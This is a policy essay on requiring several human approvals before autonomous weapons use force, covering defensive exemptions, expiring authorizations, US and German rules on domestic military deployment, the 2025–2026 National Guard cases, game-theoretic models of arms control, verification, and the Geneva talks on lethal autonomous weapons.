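The law on self-defense has come under the same pressure. In the 1840s Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, argued that a state may strike first only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The handicap argument is strongest under almost exactly those conditions. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration argued that governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Six months later it invaded Iraq,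 after months of preparation that left plenty of time for deliberation.

The main American exemption is fairly well worded on this point, because "intercept" does not cover striking a missile that is still on its truck. The clause on uncrewed craft is weaker. Suppose a navy sends a robot boat into enemy-controlled waters. The enemy's radar starts tracking it, and an automated escort destroys the radar to protect the boat. A lawyer could call this defending a deployed vessel by engaging equipment, and the clause does not require the enemy to have fired. By sending more boats, the navy could destroy an entire coastal defense network while claiming self-defense each time.

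The directive has a safeguard against this. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for other purposes without the three officials' approval, and the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply. But the commander's own side decides what counts as defending the boat. A better exemption would restore the missing words for uncrewed craft, so that their defenses could engage only incoming weapons. It could also deny automatic defense to any drone outside an area the approvers had named.

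Limits on target classes are easier to enforce when the weapon physically cannot attack anything else. A gun with a range of only a mile or two cannot bombard a city, whatever its software permits. Many modern interceptors are more versatile. The SM-6 is a naval air-defense missile, but it can also attack ships, and it hit a decommissioned frigate in a 2016 test. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would greatly increase production of the SM-6 and eight other munitions, with $40.6 billion in new multiyear contracts. Only software and orders restrict a missile like this to defense, so outsiders would have to audit both.

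### Consent that outlives its purpose

Critics of broad advance consent often point to the authorization for the use of military force that Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Only one legislator voted against it. It allowed the president to use force against those he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or sheltered the people responsible. It named no country and had no end date.

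Barack Obama's administration relied on the 2001 authorization for the use of military force to bomb the Islamic State in 2014, though al-Qaeda had disowned the group earlier that year. It later applied the authorization to al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist in 2001. The legal argument for including the Islamic State had some basis, since the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, which American troops had fought for years. Each extension was small, but together they took the authorization far beyond what legislators had voted for. In 2015 Obama asked Congress for a new authorization against the Islamic State that would expire after three years. Congress never voted on it, and the war continued under the 2001 authorization.

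The 2002 authorization against Iraq stayed in force until 2025, even though its target, Saddam Hussein's government, fell within weeks of the invasion. Trump's first administration cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. The House voted to repeal it in September 2025 as part of a defense policy bill (Shane, 2025, *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal*). The repeal became law that December and left the 2001 authorization in place.

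With an expiry date, the president would need majorities in both chambers to continue an authorization. Without one, Congress has to repeal it, and the president can veto the repeal. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president backed by 34 senators can keep an old authorization in force. Expiry also limits how long an authorization can outlast the need for it. If the need ends at a random moment and the approvers then decline to renew, the authorization outlasts the need by an average of half its length, which is 36 hours for the ship and six months for a one-year authorization.

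Governments can get around such deadlines. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, gives a president 60 days to obtain Congress's consent for hostilities or start withdrawing. When the deadline passed during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American troops faced little danger. A government fighting with machines could make that argument in almost any war. An expiry date built into the weapon is harder to get around. If the ship's automatic mode needed a cryptographic key that expired at noon on Thursday, the government could not restart it by issuing a legal opinion, though it might be able to by replacing the software.

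Renewal also does little to limit a power when the body that wants it can renew it alone. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 was due to lapse in November 2022, but the Department of Defense could keep it in force by certifying its own text as current. A vote by outsiders is better, although it can become routine. Britain's Parliament has to renew the legal basis of the armed forces every year, a practice that grew out of a 1689 ban on keeping a peacetime army without its consent. The vote now attracts almost no attention, but it may still deter a government that expects to lose it.

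Expiry dates on authorizations offer less protection against a coup. The Soviet coup of August 1991 began and collapsed in about three days, so plotters could carry out a similar one under a single 72-hour authorization. Limits on where force may be used matter more, because permission to defend a ship in a distant strait is useless to plotters in the capital. The standing American exemption for defending installations has no geographic limit, so plotters who had seized a ministry could use its automated defenses to fire on vehicles and drones sent to retake it.

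## Strict approval at home, looser approval abroad

A state could also answer the handicap argument by requiring many approvals for force at home and few or none abroad. To seize power, a leader needs domestic coercion, meaning force that a state uses against people on its own territory, and he rarely has to decide on it within seconds. The missiles and drone swarms that leave only seconds to respond come mostly from outside.

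Even governments in a hurry take hours or days to send troops into their own cities. Protests against immigration raids began in Los Angeles on June 6, 2025. President Trump called up the National Guard on June 7, and the first troops deployed on June 8. With the response times assumed earlier, five approvers who all had to agree would need 137 seconds on average. If each took 30 times as long, they would still finish in about 70 minutes.

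Extra time also means that requiring unanimity blocks far fewer lawful orders. Suppose that having a few hours to reach approvers and explain the facts lowered each one's rate of failing to approve lawful orders from the 5 percent assumed earlier to 1 percent. Requiring all five to approve would then block about 5 percent of lawful orders instead of nearly a quarter, without letting more unlawful ones through.

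Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists several ways to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition, including multi-party authorization, a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, in which software keeps a weapon from operating outside a permitted area. The United States and Germany already have separate legal rules for using force at home, but wrote them for human soldiers.

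### The American rules

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the military to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The National Constitution Center traces the act to the end of Reconstruction, when federal troops left the former Confederate states, which had strongly opposed the troops' role in enforcing the law.

Troops may police Americans only with the consent of Congress, but Congress gave much of that consent long ago in the Insurrection Act, a group of laws it passed between 1792 and 1871. Under one provision, a state's legislature or governor has to ask for help. Under the others, the president can send troops against a state's wishes. He can do so if he considers that unrest has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of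 constitutional rights that their state is not protecting. He first has to order the people involved to disperse, but nobody else has to agree, and the act sets no end date for a deployment.

The original law was closer to distributed approval. In 1792 Congress let the president call out the militia to enforce federal law only after a federal judge certified that the courts and marshals could not cope. Justice James Wilson gave that certification in August 1794, and George Washington then marched against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the requirement the next year.

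Restoring the requirement for a judge's consent would probably work better than giving governors a veto. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, and Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort them in. The governor would have vetoed that deployment, but a judge's consent would have been easy to get because a federal judge had already ordered the school to admit the students.

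Presidents have used the act less freely than its text allows. According to Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), a summary of a June briefing for congressional staff, specialists traced this restraint partly to a 1960s Justice Department opinion. Under that opinion, a president may use the act only in narrow circumstances, such as when an overwhelmed state asks for help or when troops are needed to enforce court orders. The specialists also warned that judges might hesitate to overrule a president who relied on the broader text.

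Some law professors think judges could be bolder. EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026) reports Joshua Braver's argument that, given the history of the Insurrection Act, courts owe the president broad deference under only one of its four triggers. Braver and Desai's *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (2026) finds substantial limits on the president in the drafting history. One judge could use these arguments to stop a deployment, but another could reject them. McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026) proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. That would constrain the president more firmly, but Congress would have to pass it.

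A president can also avoid the Posse Comitatus Act without invoking the Insurrection Act. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover National Guard troops who serve under their governor. It also does not cover civilian agencies, so a president who wanted armed drones in American cities could give them to immigration officers instead of soldiers. And because the act is a criminal statute, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute violations.

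### The National Guard cases

In Los Angeles, Trump relied on Section 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president take control of state National Guard troops during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Trump sent 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines. California sued in *Newsom v. Trump*, and on June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the Guard to the governor. The Ninth Circuit (2025) suspended that order a week later, holding that judges could ask only whether the president had a plausible, good-faith basis for his decision.

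Breyer then held a trial and ruled on September 2 that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. His findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) show how officials can stretch a legal boundary without openly rejecting it. Everyone at an army briefing on June 7 had agreed that the act applied, and the troops' training slides listed twelve law enforcement functions that it prohibited. But the Defense Department told commanders that the troops could perform four of them, including crowd control and security patrols, saying that the orders Trump and Hegseth had issued on June 7 created a constitutional exception. An army representative also emailed federal agencies telling them to replace "security" with "protection" in their requests for troops. The troops could perform an activity only if the agencies could describe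 it as protection.

The soldiers were supposed to report violations, but none is known to have done so. The human check failed quietly, since lawyers had assured the troops that their orders were legal. Automated forces would be at least as easy to redirect if their software permitted "protection" at home and let the requesting agency define the term.

Two days after Breyer's ruling, the appeals court blocked it in a single paragraph of fewer than 100 words (Lord, 2025, *Appeals court temporarily lifts restrictions on Trump’s LA National Guard deployment*). In December, the government filed its *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025) in a separate appeal in the case. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided that appeal.

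Judges moved faster in Chicago. Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard on October 4, 2025, and sent Texas troops there the next day. A district judge barred both steps within a week. An appeals court let Trump keep control of the troops but not deploy them, and he asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the government deploy the National Guard in Illinois while the case continued. The majority concluded that "regular forces" in Section 12406 likely means the military, not civilian officers as the government had argued. On this reading, a president can rely on that clause only if he has legal authority to enforce the law with the military and the military is unable to do the job. The government had identified no such authority for Illinois. Three justices dissented. The ruling was preliminary,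 and the majority did not decide how far judges may review a president's findings.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He noted that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to use the regular military to protect federal staff and property. He warned that presidents might therefore use the regular military more and the Guard less. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) raises the same concern. A strict approval rule for one kind of force could similarly push a leader toward another kind, so a rule for drones would have to cover every agency that could operate them.

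The government complied with *Trump v. Illinois*. It withdrew its request to continue the Oregon deployment, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) recorded in January that Oregon's troops were on their way to demobilize. Chief Judge Murguia (2026) dismissed the Oregon appeals in February at the government's request. In Illinois, the two sides agreed to drop the appeal, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center.

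On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Los Angeles call-up had probably been illegal too. It found that Trump's claim of a "rebellion" was not even within a "range of honest judgment", according to a press release from the governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin (2026) considers the decision important because it limits how much judges must defer to the president (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). But the ruling came more than 16 months after the call-up, when the troops had already gone home.

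The National Guard deployment in Washington, D.C. continues. The president has more power over the Guard there because the city is not a state and has no governor. Trump sent troops in August 2025, and their number peaked at about 5,000 in the summer of 2026. Judge Jia Cobb ruled the deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue during the case, and the government has extended it until January 2029, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). On October 14, 2026, the appeals judges asked whether a president's authority there has any limits. The government's lawyer replied that the president has to be helping the civil authorities, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The court does not appear to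 have ruled by early December. A coup is most likely to happen in the capital, so it is a bad place to have the fewest independent approvers.

Courts do enforce the boundary, but slowly and unevenly. In all these cases, troops could move without a judge's approval, and judges could only order them to stop. The delay in Los Angeles therefore worked against California. It would have worked against the government if the troops had needed a judge's approval before leaving their bases.

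### The German rules

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is stricter. Under Article 87a, the government may use the armed forces for purposes other than defense only where the constitution expressly allows it, as Article 35 does for disasters.

| Situation | Who must consent | Who can end the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster within one state (Article 35) | The state has to request help | The state can withdraw its request |
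| Disaster affecting several states (Article 35) | The federal cabinet | The Bundesrat |
| Armed insurgents who threaten the constitutional order (Article 87a) | The federal cabinet, and only if the police are inadequate and the state is unwilling or unable to act | Either chamber |

A leader who wanted to bypass these limits could try to have parliament declare a state of defense, which gives the army limited additional tasks at home, such as protecting civilian property. The declaration normally requires the Bundesrat's consent and two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag. But if an armed attack has begun and the responsible bodies cannot act, then under the constitution, the declaration counts as already made. A leader could try to exploit this clause by faking an attack and keeping legislators from meeting.

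After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006, largely because using it would have sacrificed innocent passengers. In 2012 the court accepted that the army might use military weapons at home in a disaster of catastrophic proportions, but not because a crowd of demonstrators had become dangerous. It also held that the whole cabinet, not the defense minister alone, has to approve such a deployment, even in urgent cases.

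German judges were therefore willing to accept the risk that a plane might hit its target before the ministers had agreed. This is the closest existing precedent for strict approval at home. But the ministers are not very independent, because the chancellor can have them dismissed. The Bundesrat is a better check because its members come from the state governments, which the chancellor does not appoint, but it can act only after a deployment has begun. Germany is also a poor example of looser approval abroad, because its parliament has to vote on most foreign deployments.

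### Drones over home territory

The argument for separate rules is weakest when an attack is both domestic and urgent. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks parked inside Russia and damaged bombers at bases thousands of kilometers from the front. A rule requiring five approvals before any automated weapon could fire inside Russia would have protected the attackers by delaying defensive fire.

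American law already treats drones as an exception. It normally classes them as aircraft, so destroying one is a federal crime, but one statute lets the Defense Department protect certain military sites in the United States, including those connected with nuclear forces. Authorized personnel may track a drone that threatens these sites, warn its operator, jam it, take control of it, or destroy it with reasonable force. A 2018 law gives the Homeland Security and Justice Departments similar powers at places such as federal buildings and major public events. In December 2025 Congress extended counter-drone powers to trained state and local police.

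The approvals mostly come beforehand. Officials decide which sites to protect and coordinate the methods with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the statutes do not require a separate approval for each drone. This authorizes force in advance against a class of targets with nobody aboard, much like the terms for the ship in the earlier example. A state could keep such an exemption and still require several approvals before a machine fired on people. The exemption would be safest for nets and jammers, which can do little direct harm to a crowd. A rapid-fire gun is more dangerous because only its software and operators keep it from aiming at people below the drone.

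Officials who have the legal power to shoot may still choose not to use it. Unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 days in December 2023, and nobody shot them down. Legal limits were part of the reason, but officials also worried that jamming could disrupt emergency calls and airliners. Several people had ample time to confer over those 17 days, so the number of approvers had little to do with the inaction.

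A hijacked airliner is a harder case, because people are aboard and the decision may take minutes. On September 11 the military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked plane, the most it got for any of the four. Under the response times assumed earlier, all five members of a unanimous panel would almost always answer within nine minutes. Their approval might still have come too late, because the fighters also needed time and took off after the plane had struck the World Trade Center.

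### Moving people and places across the line

A government could avoid strict domestic rules by claiming its opponents are foreign agents or enemy fighters. The wording of a rule can make this easier. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told Senator Rand Paul that the president had no authority to use an armed drone to kill "an American not engaged in combat on American soil". Paul accepted the answer, but it leaves open who decides whether an American is engaged in combat.

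The law on elections has a similar weakness. It bars federal officials from bringing troops to polling places except to repel "armed enemies of the United States". One specialist at the Brookings session feared that the administration might cite foreign interference or terrorism to get around that ban and the Posse Comitatus Act.

In September 2025, President Trump designated antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organization. Two months later, the State Department listed four European groups it linked to antifa as foreign terrorist organizations. Neither step authorizes military force. But if a rule loosened the approval requirements for force against foreign terrorists and their associates, it would give officials a reason to look for links between domestic groups and foreign terrorists.

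A rule based on location is harder to manipulate. If every attack inside the country's borders needs several approvals, officials can't avoid them by calling the target a terrorist. The rule would also protect foreigners on home territory, whom a rule about citizens would leave out. But officials can still change the legal status of a place. In April 2025 Trump began transferring a strip of federal land along the Mexican border to the military. The strip became part of army bases, so soldiers could detain migrants there as trespassers. The approvers should define the restricted area by coordinates, so that turning a street into a military zone would not unlock the weapons.

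Geofencing could enforce those coordinates on drones that serve both at home and abroad, but it depends on the drone determining its location correctly. Russian and Ukrainian forces routinely jam and fake satellite navigation signals. An enemy could lock a drone abroad by faking a home location, and a usurper could unlock one at home by faking a foreign location. Navigation that also uses terrain and onboard motion sensors would make both tricks harder. A drone near the border may have to fire across it, so the rule should consider the target's location as well as the drone's.

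Civil war is the hardest case because both parts of the argument fail. The fighting is domestic, yet it can be as fast as any foreign war, and some of the approvers may have joined the other side. In 1861, a panel that included the governors of the seceding states could have blocked every order Abraham Lincoln gave. A state could let the remaining approvers replace members who take up arms against it, but a usurper could falsely accuse honest approvers of doing so. Requiring a court to confirm each removal would help, but it would cause delay when the government may have the least time to spare. Once organized fighting begins, the approvers could also authorize force for a whole region at once, since an army that needs approval for each battle will probably lose.

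### Separate forces

Relabelling is easiest when one force does both jobs. In Los Angeles the same troops could move from guarding a building to controlling a crowd because officials had redescribed their work. If the state instead gave domestic and external tasks to different organizations, with different equipment and commanders, someone would also have to move the war drones, load maps of home territory and persuade another chain of command to accept the mission. Each step would take time and give people a chance to notice or refuse.

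The domestic force might not need lethal autonomous weapons. Police officers can fire their own weapons when they have to shoot within seconds, and a machine that carries a camera or blocks a street doesn't need to be able to kill. A complete ban would be easier to audit than a panel of approvers, because an inspector who found such a weapon in a police depot would know at once that the ban had been broken.

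Many governments have kept rival armed forces to protect themselves from coups. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, found that these forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, partly because regular officers resent it. Generals who command robots might resent a rival force too, even though the robots would not. Rival forces also protect a leader who is planning to take more power, and keeping them separate gives little protection against a president who commands both.

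People outside both chains of command should therefore decide whether external weapons can be used at home. Long-range weapons make this more important, because a drone that can fly 1,000 miles can threaten the capital from its base. Keeping the forces apart would also cost money and become unpopular in a crisis, especially if Harold Lasswell's "garrison state" thesis is right that lasting foreign danger concentrates power at home.

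External forces would still have to fight at home during an invasion, but large invasions usually take long enough to prepare that approvers can consent beforehand. Russia massed troops around Ukraine for months before it attacked in February 2022, which would have given approvers time to authorize automated defenses in the border regions while keeping those in Kyiv locked. If the army then had to retreat toward the capital, the approvers would have to decide whether to extend the authorized area, and they could do so as the front moved.

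## Limiting automation by agreement with rivals

A state that authorizes force in advance, or relaxes its rules only abroad, takes its rivals' behavior as given. Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. If each would rather keep human approvals and drops them only because it expects the others to, a mutual limit on automation could leave them all better off.

### Two versions of the problem

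Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approvals for attacks or drop them. The first number in each cell is the outcome for A, the second is the outcome for B, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes look like this:

| | B keeps approvals | B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approvals | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A drops approvals | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep requiring several human approvals for force. If B keeps its approvals, A's payoff is 5 if it drops its own and 4 if it keeps them. If B drops its approvals, A's payoff is 2 if it drops its own and 0 if it keeps them. A therefore does better by dropping its approvals whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both drop them and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each by keeping them. A promise to keep approvals doesn't help,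 because each side gains by breaking it.

A stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma in only one payoff. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare.

| | B keeps approvals | B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approvals | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops approvals | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

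Dropping approvals alone now yields 3 instead of 5, so A does best to keep its approvals if B keeps its own. If A thinks B will do so with probability p, keeping approvals yields 4p on average and dropping them yields 3p + 2(1 − p). Keeping them is better when p is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can still drop their approvals and get 2 each if they distrust one another.

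In both tables, a state is assumed to lose 2 by dropping approvals, because coups and accidents become more likely, and to lose 4 if it is the only slow side in a war. The tables differ in how much a state gains from being the only fast side, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt. Rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than the loss from dropping approvals, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller.

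A state gains a lot by breaking an agreement to keep human approvals if a fast attacker can destroy most of the other side's forces before anyone responds. It gains little if speed mainly helps a defender, or if the slower side can catch up. A state that can switch off its own approvals an hour into a war limits its rival's advantage to that hour, but being able to do so also makes its promise to keep approvals harder to believe.

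How much a state loses by being the only slow side also depends on its own rules. Suppose advance authorization and a defensive exemption cut that loss from 4 to 1. In the stag hunt, a state that kept its approvals while its rival dropped them would then get 3, compared with 2 if it dropped them too. It would have no reason to drop its approvals and would not need a treaty to keep them.

All this assumes that leaders want to avoid the risk of a coup. A leader who resents the veto holders may welcome their removal and drop approvals even if he trusts his rivals completely. An agreement would not change his preferences, but it would take away the excuse that foreigners forced him to do so.

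Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told a summit on military AI in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". He meant that they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. That describes a stag hunt equally well, and in a stag hunt governments mostly need reassurance about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma they also need a way to catch and punish cheats.

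Inspections can deter cheating even if they catch only some violations. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of exposing a violation before a war, and the other side responds by dropping its approvals too. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating then yields 2q + 5(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 4 from complying once q is above one-third. But if being the only fast side were decisive, and successful cheating yielded 13 instead of 5, inspectors would have to expose more than about 82 percent of violations.

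### What inspectors could check

Even one-third may be too optimistic if the treaty covers approval itself. A drone that waits for three officers to approve each attack can look identical to one that does not. The difference may be a line of code, which satellites cannot photograph and technicians can change overnight.

Inspectors who read the software would still need to confirm that thousands of drones would run the same version when a war began. Few militaries would agree to show them the software, because it would reveal how the drones recognize targets, which would help an enemy fool the drones. A sealed chip that prevented the warhead from arming without the approvers' cryptographic signatures would reveal less, but the owner could replace it after the inspectors left. Even correct software would not prevent a general from ordering three officers to approve every request.

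Other states may find a requirement for human approval easier to believe if the approvers come from independent institutions rather than the officer corps. If an opposition legislator and a judge hold vetoes, a government can't secretly remove those vetoes unless both people stay silent. This makes distributed approval more credible than a simple promise of human control, but mostly between states that have real oppositions and courts, since a Chinese judge's silence, for example, would be weak evidence that the veto was still in place.

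Past arms control treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count. New START, which restricted American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year, though Russia stopped taking part in 2023. Inspectors could also count robot warships and large drones, which need ports and runways, but not small drones, since Ukraine alone builds millions a year, many from commercial parts.

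Limits on where forces may be based are more promising because forces based farther away take longer to arrive. A drone that flies at 200 kilometers an hour needs 90 minutes to reach a border from a base 300 kilometers away, but only nine minutes from a base 30 kilometers away. Satellites could watch for large units moving into the forbidden zone, though a country could smuggle in small ones by truck. Basing limits would help much less against ballistic missiles, which cover 300 kilometers in a few minutes.

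Range is also fairly easy to observe, since a state has to test a long-range weapon before relying on it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A similar ban on long-range drones that can attack without an operator would be hard to check, because the same airframe can fly with or without an operator, depending on its software. Banning all drones above a certain range would be easier to check but would also ban drones that both sides use under human control.

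Communications links provide indirect evidence of whether a human approves each attack. Last-moment approval requires a link between the drone and the person, so a rival that sees drones keep attacking moving targets under heavy jamming can infer that they don't need a link. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on fiber-optic cables many kilometers long, and an inspector could confirm that such a drone has no radio and little onboard computing. But a link does not show whether a person or another computer is at the other end.

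The number of staff is a better clue. If each attack needs three approvals and each approval takes one person a minute, a unit with 60 approvers can authorize at most 1,200 attacks an hour. Foreign observers who watched it practice 5,000 attacks on separate targets in an hour would know it was not following the rule. Exercises could show this without revealing any code, as long as the state did not save its fastest methods for a real war. The START treaty of 1991 also dealt with secret testing. It required the two sides to exchange the data their missiles transmitted during flight tests and, in most cases, barred them from encrypting it.

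States could also keep records of who approved each attack. To make forgery harder, a military could deposit a digital fingerprint of its records with a neutral body each day. This short code would no longer match the records if anyone changed them later. After a disputed strike, the military would reveal only the records for that strike. It could still write false records at the time, and the method would expose a violation only after an attack. Records would therefore be more useful for settling disputes over accidents between wary neighbors than for detecting preparations for a surprise war.

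Almost all of these checks measure what a force could do without human approval and provide little evidence of whether a human approves. Negotiators would probably get further by limiting the size, range and location of automated forces, and treating human approval as a promise that rivals would have less reason to break under those limits.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have so far concentrated on human control. Most of their discussions have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017. The talks suffered a setback at a conference in December 2021, when the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the countries that opposed a ban (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to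 stop killer robots*).

In 2023 the members asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. Most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about whether existing law requires such control. Austria and Pakistan said it does, while the United States called control and judgment useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

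Some disputes over wording would decide which weapons a treaty covers. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, while most others feared that it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. China has called for banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one of the features it listed in a 2022 working paper is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have every listed feature to count as unacceptable, China could support the ban and still build machines that attack without approval, as long as they could be switched off.

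Support for a treaty grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month, all 128 members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

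The members then held their review conference, which takes place every five years, from November 16 to 21, 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that kill without human control, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

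*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the final night of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Supporters of legal rules first proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By two in the morning on Saturday, they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

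*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. This is partly right, since the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the members have until 2028 to draft it, have not promised to make it binding, and can each still block it.

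Under this consensus rule, any of the 128 states can block a text. Even if each state independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting it, all of them would accept it only 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, the states that refuse are those with the most to lose, which is also why their consent would be valuable.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favor in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Russia voted against both and China abstained on both. The United States supported them. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution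 on autonomous weapons*.

These votes exaggerate how much states agree. The 2025 resolution asked only that the Geneva group finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. American policy has also moved away from agreed limits. In November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American objection that the measure might lead to centralized global control of a critical technology.

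Even a strict Geneva treaty might do little for distributed approval, because a single commander could provide the human control it required. The convention also rests on the laws of war, which do not cover ordinary policing or riots, so a president could comply with it while using drones against demonstrators. The treaty would help distributed approval mainly indirectly, by making rivals keep one person involved in each attack and so reducing the disadvantage for states that wanted three.

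### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on human control in one case. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This agreement was easier to reach than one limiting drones because neither leader gave up anything he was known to want. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. A nuclear launch is also a single, rare decision, whereas a drone war involves thousands of attacks a day. Because missile submarines are likely to survive a first strike, a nuclear state can wait hours to retaliate and still deter an attack, but an air-defense crew that waited that long would lose whatever it was defending.

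The statement also protects the leaders' own power, because it keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with them rather than a machine. Requiring several people's approval would make them share that decision. Biden and Xi could therefore endorse human control without accepting any check on their own authority. They also did not have to define a weapon or admit an inspector, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the two countries could accept a verified limit on automation.

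Even the commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has been hard to extend. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans, not machines, ultimately control the use of these weapons. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and Klare reports that the United States and Russia voted against it.

### Whether a treaty binds only the scrupulous

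Skeptics object that an honest state will obey a limit on automation while a dishonest one secretly breaks it, so the treaty helps the cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the honest state would get 0 and the cheat 5. The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives the objection some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it remained a party until 2019. Open societies also find it harder to cheat, because their engineers can go to the press and their legislators can ask questions.

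The current trend also favors the skeptics. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, 40 states had endorsed the document from the summit where Brekelmans spoke as of late February 2026, compared with more than 60 for the previous one. RSIS adds that it was the first document from these summits that neither the United States nor China supported. Just Security notes that the United States has also suspended work on its own declaration on responsible military AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an American agreement on AI arms control.

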